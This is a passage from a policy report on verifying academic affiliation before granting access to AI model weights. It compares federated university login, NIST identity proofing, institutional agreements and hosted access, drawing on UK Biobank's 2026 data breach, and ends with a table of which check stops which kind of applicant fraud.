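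A gate also achieves little if a similar model is already public. RAND points out that once a developer has released a model openly, securing particular copies of it has no value. Close substitutes weaken the case for a gate in the same way. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other companies' open models did about as well. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

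## Stronger evidence of affiliation and what it leaves open

A developer that wants to restrict a model to academics can ask for better evidence than a working email address or an uploaded letter. The university can confirm the applicant's role at login, a specialist company can check the applicant's passport, or an official can sign a contract on the applicant's behalf. Each option costs more than the one before it, and each stops some frauds that the others don't.

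### Federated login and the roles universities send

Federated login takes a provider little effort per applicant, because the university has already done most of the checking. The roles that universities send with a login come from a shared vocabulary called eduPerson, and Internet2's *eduPersonAffiliation* lists eight permitted values. The meanings below come from AAF's *eduPersonAffiliation*, a guide by the federation through which Australian universities share logins.

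| Role | Meaning in the Australian federation |
|---|---|
| faculty | Academic or research staff |
| student | Undergraduate or postgraduate student |
| staff | All staff |
| employee | Someone employed other than as staff, such as a contractor |
| member | All of the above, plus others with normal privileges, such as visiting scholars |
| affiliate | Someone whose relationship falls short of full membership |
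| alum | Graduate |
| library-walk-in | Someone physically present in the library |

A person can have several roles at once. Universities can also send a role joined to a domain, as in student@example.edu. This value describes the person's role, although it looks like an email address. Internet2 requires the part after the @ sign to be the domain of the identity system that created the value, so the provider can see which university is confirming the role.

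A university can update a person's role when their position changes, even if their email address stays the same. It can stop describing Ruth as a student while leaving her mailbox open, and it can label a visiting consultant an affiliate even if the consultant's address looks like a professor's. This helps only providers that read the role.

TENET, which runs South Africa's academic network, warns that federations have interpreted these roles differently and that only some of the roles have widely accepted meanings. In Australia, for example, "employee" means someone like a contractor, whereas Internet2 considers the term unnecessary wherever "faculty" and "staff" are in common use. A provider that accepts all employees could therefore be admitting different kinds of people in different countries.

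"Student" has a clearer meaning, but it covers first-year undergraduates as well as doctoral students. SheerID can't tell the two apart either, and says student documents don't usually show the level of study. This hardly matters for a discount on a coding tool, but it matters more to a developer that wants to give model weights only to researchers, because neither check shows whether a student does any research.

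### What the REFEDS levels add

A role's reliability depends on the university's reasons for assigning it. REFEDS (2023), an international group of academic login federations, publishes a framework that universities can use to tell providers how carefully the university checked someone. Universities report this for each person separately, so a professor and an online student at the same university can have different levels of assurance.

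| Identity claim | What the university did |
|---|---|
| Low | Accepted the identity the person stated, without asking for evidence |
| Medium | Examined identity evidence that appeared genuine and appeared to belong to the person |
| High | Also checked the evidence's security features and confirmed the identity with a trusted source |
| Local-enterprise | Checked well enough, in its own judgment, to let the person use its critical internal systems |

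The fourth claim is independent of the other three. The provider can learn from it how much risk the university accepts for itself, for example in the systems that manage its spending or student records.

In another claim, the university promises that the role it sends reflects its records within the previous 31 days or, in a stricter version, the previous working day. The promise covers students, faculty, staff, employees and members, but not graduates or affiliates.

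The 31 days run from when the university updates its records, which may be long after the person leaves. Some universities let students keep their role until the end of the following semester. If Ruth had graduated at the end of May and her university had kept her role active through December, a provider might still have seen "student" at the end of January, eight months after she graduated, even though every claim the university made was accurate.

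REFEDS groups the claims into two profiles. Cappuccino, for low-risk research, requires medium identity assurance, and Espresso requires high assurance. Both require the 31-day promise if the university sends one of the covered roles.

Neither profile covers the strength of the login. GÉANT's *What is RAF* explains that separate REFEDS standards do. Someone who phishes a professor's password therefore logs in with the professor's high identity level. REFEDS advises services that need high assurance to require multi-factor login as well.

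Some universities reassign old usernames to new people after a gap of at least a year, so a provider that ties its approval to a username could give one person's access to another without any fraud. REFEDS defines a separate claim for identifiers that a university never reassigns.

### The weakest university in the federation

A university can take part in the framework by declaring that it meets baseline expectations, such as applying security practices and publishing contact details, without making any claim about anyone's identity. If a provider accepts logins from every university in a federation, a fraudster can choose to enroll at the least careful one.

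In an invented example, a federation has 1,000 universities, of which 990 stop 99% of fake enrollments and ten stop only half. The universities stop about 98.5% on average, but a fraudster who knows which ten to try has a 50% chance of getting a genuine account on the first attempt.

Fraudsters have exploited this route. In July 2020, a security analyst at Northeast Wisconsin Technical College told a mailing list for university security staff that the college was receiving an unusual number of fake applications. A blog had listed it among dozens of colleges where outsiders could get free accounts. The college had also waived or postponed some fees because of the pandemic, which the analyst believed was contributing to the problem. Von Welch, who directed a cybersecurity center funded by the US National Science Foundation, replied that he had seen attackers fraudulently obtain university accounts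 and use them through federated login to abuse outside services.

Welch gave no number of cases and didn't name the services, so his message is evidence that this happens but not of how often. He advised colleges to ask the people who run their login systems to look for signs of outgoing abuse. This is useful because the college can see which services an account logs in to, while each service sees only its own visitors.

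A provider can protect itself by accepting only people whose university claims high identity assurance for them. This should exclude most ghost students, but it also excludes everyone at universities that have never adopted the framework. Those universities may check people just as carefully without reporting it.

### Proving who someone is

A provider can also check an applicant's identity, or pay a company to do it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, July 2025), the current US standard published by NIST, divides identity proofing into three steps. The checker first collects enough information to single out one real person, then confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and finally confirms that the applicant is the person it belongs to.

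The standard has three identity assurance levels, or IALs.

| Level | What the checker does | What the level is designed to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Compares basic details with reliable sources and takes steps to link them to the applicant | Automated sign-ups, invented identities and misuse of stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | Collects more evidence and checks more strictly that the applicant is its rightful owner | Basic forgery, stolen documents and deception of staff |
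| IAL3 | Has a trained agent deal directly with the applicant on site, and records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | More advanced forgery, theft and deception |

NIST designed the standard for federal agencies, and other organizations can use it voluntarily. The new version also reflects advances in AI, with protections against deepfakes and against video that an attacker injects in place of a live camera feed. A check with these protections might have settled the case of the San Diego college applicant whose Zoom call made staff suspicious.

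None of the levels shows where a person works or studies. The standard requires a government identifier, such as a passport number, and recommends collecting a name, date of birth and address. A checker may collect other details, but the basic list does not include an employer or university. Temoshok and colleagues also place decisions about whether someone is entitled to a benefit outside the standard's scope. Ruth could show a valid passport to a trained agent in person and pass at IAL3 even if she had graduated two years ago.

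Identity proofing is much more useful when combined with an authoritative lookup, because it can then confirm that the applicant is the student in the records. Together they would stop Ruth, most people using a student's stolen details, and most ghost students, but not straw students, who enroll under their own names.

The standard also helps explain why document review is so weak. Even for the lowest of its three grades of evidence, the issuer must have followed formal procedures to confirm the person's identity, and the evidence must have physical or digital security features that make it hard to reproduce. A printed tuition receipt lacks those features.

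NIST defines the levels by their procedures and doesn't give an overall rate at which they catch fraud. A developer therefore can't assume that IAL2, or even IAL3, would stop 99.95% of fraudulent requests, as the strictest earlier example required.

Identity proofing also puts off honest people, as SheerID's consumer survey suggested, though presumably fewer researchers would give up if they were applying for access to a model they needed for their work. The standard provides for "trusted referees", trained staff who can decide cases where applicants lack the usual documents, but paying them adds to the cost.

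### Confirmation by the institution

In the most demanding check, an authorized official signs an agreement that makes the institution responsible if the researcher breaks it. This directly addresses whether the applicant belongs to the institution, and it gives the institution a reason to care about how the researcher uses the access.

The signature is weak evidence if the applicant can choose who signs. Shah and colleagues warn of this problem with recommendation letters, where the applicant often supplies the recommender's contact details and could supply false ones. A developer should find the official's contact details independently, which is easy for a large university but may take some work for a small institute abroad.

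UK Biobank uses institutional agreements of this kind. Researchers apply with a particular project, and everyone working on it must register. Researchers and their institutions must agree by contract never to share the data outside their own systems, and training is mandatory. Projects run for three years, after which researchers must delete any data they have downloaded. The contract allows UK Biobank to audit the deletion.

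The contracts didn't prevent the 2026 breach, because approving an institution and its project doesn't establish who is using a registered researcher's account.

The contracts did help UK Biobank respond. According to UK Biobank (2026), an anonymous researcher reported the first listing on April 14. UK Biobank reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers and found that most offered consulting or already-public statistics. By April 17 it had identified the three suspicious listings and written to three institutions demanding explanations. A developer that has only a list of personal email addresses would have no institution to write to.

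The explanations came from institutions with an interest in the outcome. One hospital reported that it had inspected every storage device the person responsible had used and found no other UK Biobank data. That may be true, but the hospital was facing a ban. *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, called the report by UK Biobank's committee "neither comprehensive nor forensic".

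UK Biobank banned the institutions involved and moved to end every approved project at two of them. The threat of such a ban gives universities a strong reason to supervise their researchers. But a ban also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, and a large university might refuse to sign for a model that only one laboratory wants.

Stricter proof of affiliation also shuts out researchers who have no institution. Vouching can help some of them. Shah and colleagues point to the preprint site arXiv, where new authors from unverified institutions need the support of someone who has already published there. But an individual who vouches for a stranger can't accept liability on the scale that a university can.

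### Repeated checks and expiry

Federated login makes it easy to recheck a user's affiliation. The university can send the user's current role with every login, so a provider can end a student's subscription soon after the university stops reporting them as a student. Students don't have to upload anything, which avoids many of the false rejections that repeated document reviews would cause. However, the provider must require users to log in through the university regularly, rather than let them create a separate password after the first visit.

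A later affiliation check cannot recover weights that a recipient has already downloaded. A developer that learns the recipient has left the university can refuse to send the next version and remind the person to delete the current one. This has some value if the developer often releases better versions, but very little if the first version was the dangerous one.

Expiry dates have the same limitation, as the hundreds of unconfirmed deletions at UK Biobank showed. UK Biobank's committee recommended auditing deletions, with more attention to riskier cases. Audits can find copies that people forgot to delete but are unlikely to find hidden ones.

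### Keeping the model on the owner's computers

Hosted access is the only one of these measures that lets the developer keep control after approving the wrong person. UK Biobank hosts data rather than a model, but its experience shows how much logging and revocation can recover.

UK Biobank originally let approved researchers download data to their own computers. In 2024 it began requiring almost all of them to work on a hosted platform that blocked downloads of its data files. Researchers could still export their results, because they needed them for publication. UK Biobank's rules prohibited putting participants' records in a results file, but no system checked for this. The people behind the 2026 listings apparently exported the data as results files.

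UK Biobank did not learn of the problem from logs. It later obtained logs going back to mid-2024 from the company that runs the platform, but warned that they might be incomplete and would take time to review. Logs are useful only if someone examines them and can act on what they show. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that logging must be linked to institutional responsibility for what happens to the data afterwards.

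UK Biobank could at least close the platform, and did so within about nine days of the tip. The closure affected every user of the resource, which UK Biobank says has served researchers in over 60 countries. In *A message for researchers*, UK Biobank promised to extend their projects and computing credits at no cost. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported that on October 22, six months later, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said an independent security company had found the platform secure, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to reopen it.

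UK Biobank decided not to reopen the platform until it could check what researchers take out. People would do the checks at first, and an automated system was due in early 2027. UK Biobank intends the checks to stop participants' data from leaving the platform while allowing research to continue.

A similar check could protect weights on a hosted computer. A model like AlphaFold 3 outputs predicted structures, which look nothing like a weights file, so the check should be easier than separating health records from health statistics. The check becomes much harder when researchers retrain the model, because they then have a legitimate reason to take out a new weights file. That file may contain most of what made the original valuable or dangerous, so the developer would probably have to keep the retrained model on the hosted computer too.

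Hosted access also limits researchers in other ways. The owner may offer fewer features, as Google DeepMind does on its public AlphaFold server. It may replace the model before someone else can repeat an experiment, and may be able to see unpublished work. If the service closes, researchers whose projects depend on it have to stop, as UK Biobank's users did.

AI companies can host a model themselves and give access only to a list of trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so that wrongly admitting someone doesn't also give them the weights.

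### Which check stops which fraud

The table is based on the assumptions that the provider reads the role a university sends and that the official who signs knows the applicant. Hosted access limits what these people can take and how long they can stay, but it has no column because it doesn't stop any of them from getting in.

| Fraud | Federated login with a current role | Identity proofing | Confirmation by an official | Repeated role checks |
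|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account of a current student | No, unless the login needs a second step | Yes, unless the thief can pass as the owner | Yes, if the official contacts the owner directly | Only after the owner regains the account |
| Graduate with an old address | Yes, once any grace period ends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alias in another researcher's name | Yes, if the university sends the account holder's real name | Yes | Yes | No |
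| Ghost student with a stolen or invented identity | No | Usually | Yes | Only after the college removes the student |
| Straw student enrolled under their own name | No | No | Probably | Only after the college removes the student |
| Forged enrollment document | Yes, because the forger has no university login | No, because the forger may use their real name | Yes | Yes, because the university has no role to send |
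| One group using many accounts | Makes each account harder to get | Yes, if the provider allows one account per person | Yes | No |
| Colleague using a registered researcher's account | No | No, if the check happens only at sign-up | No | No |
| Genuine researcher who leaks or misuses the model | No | No | Deters some people | No |
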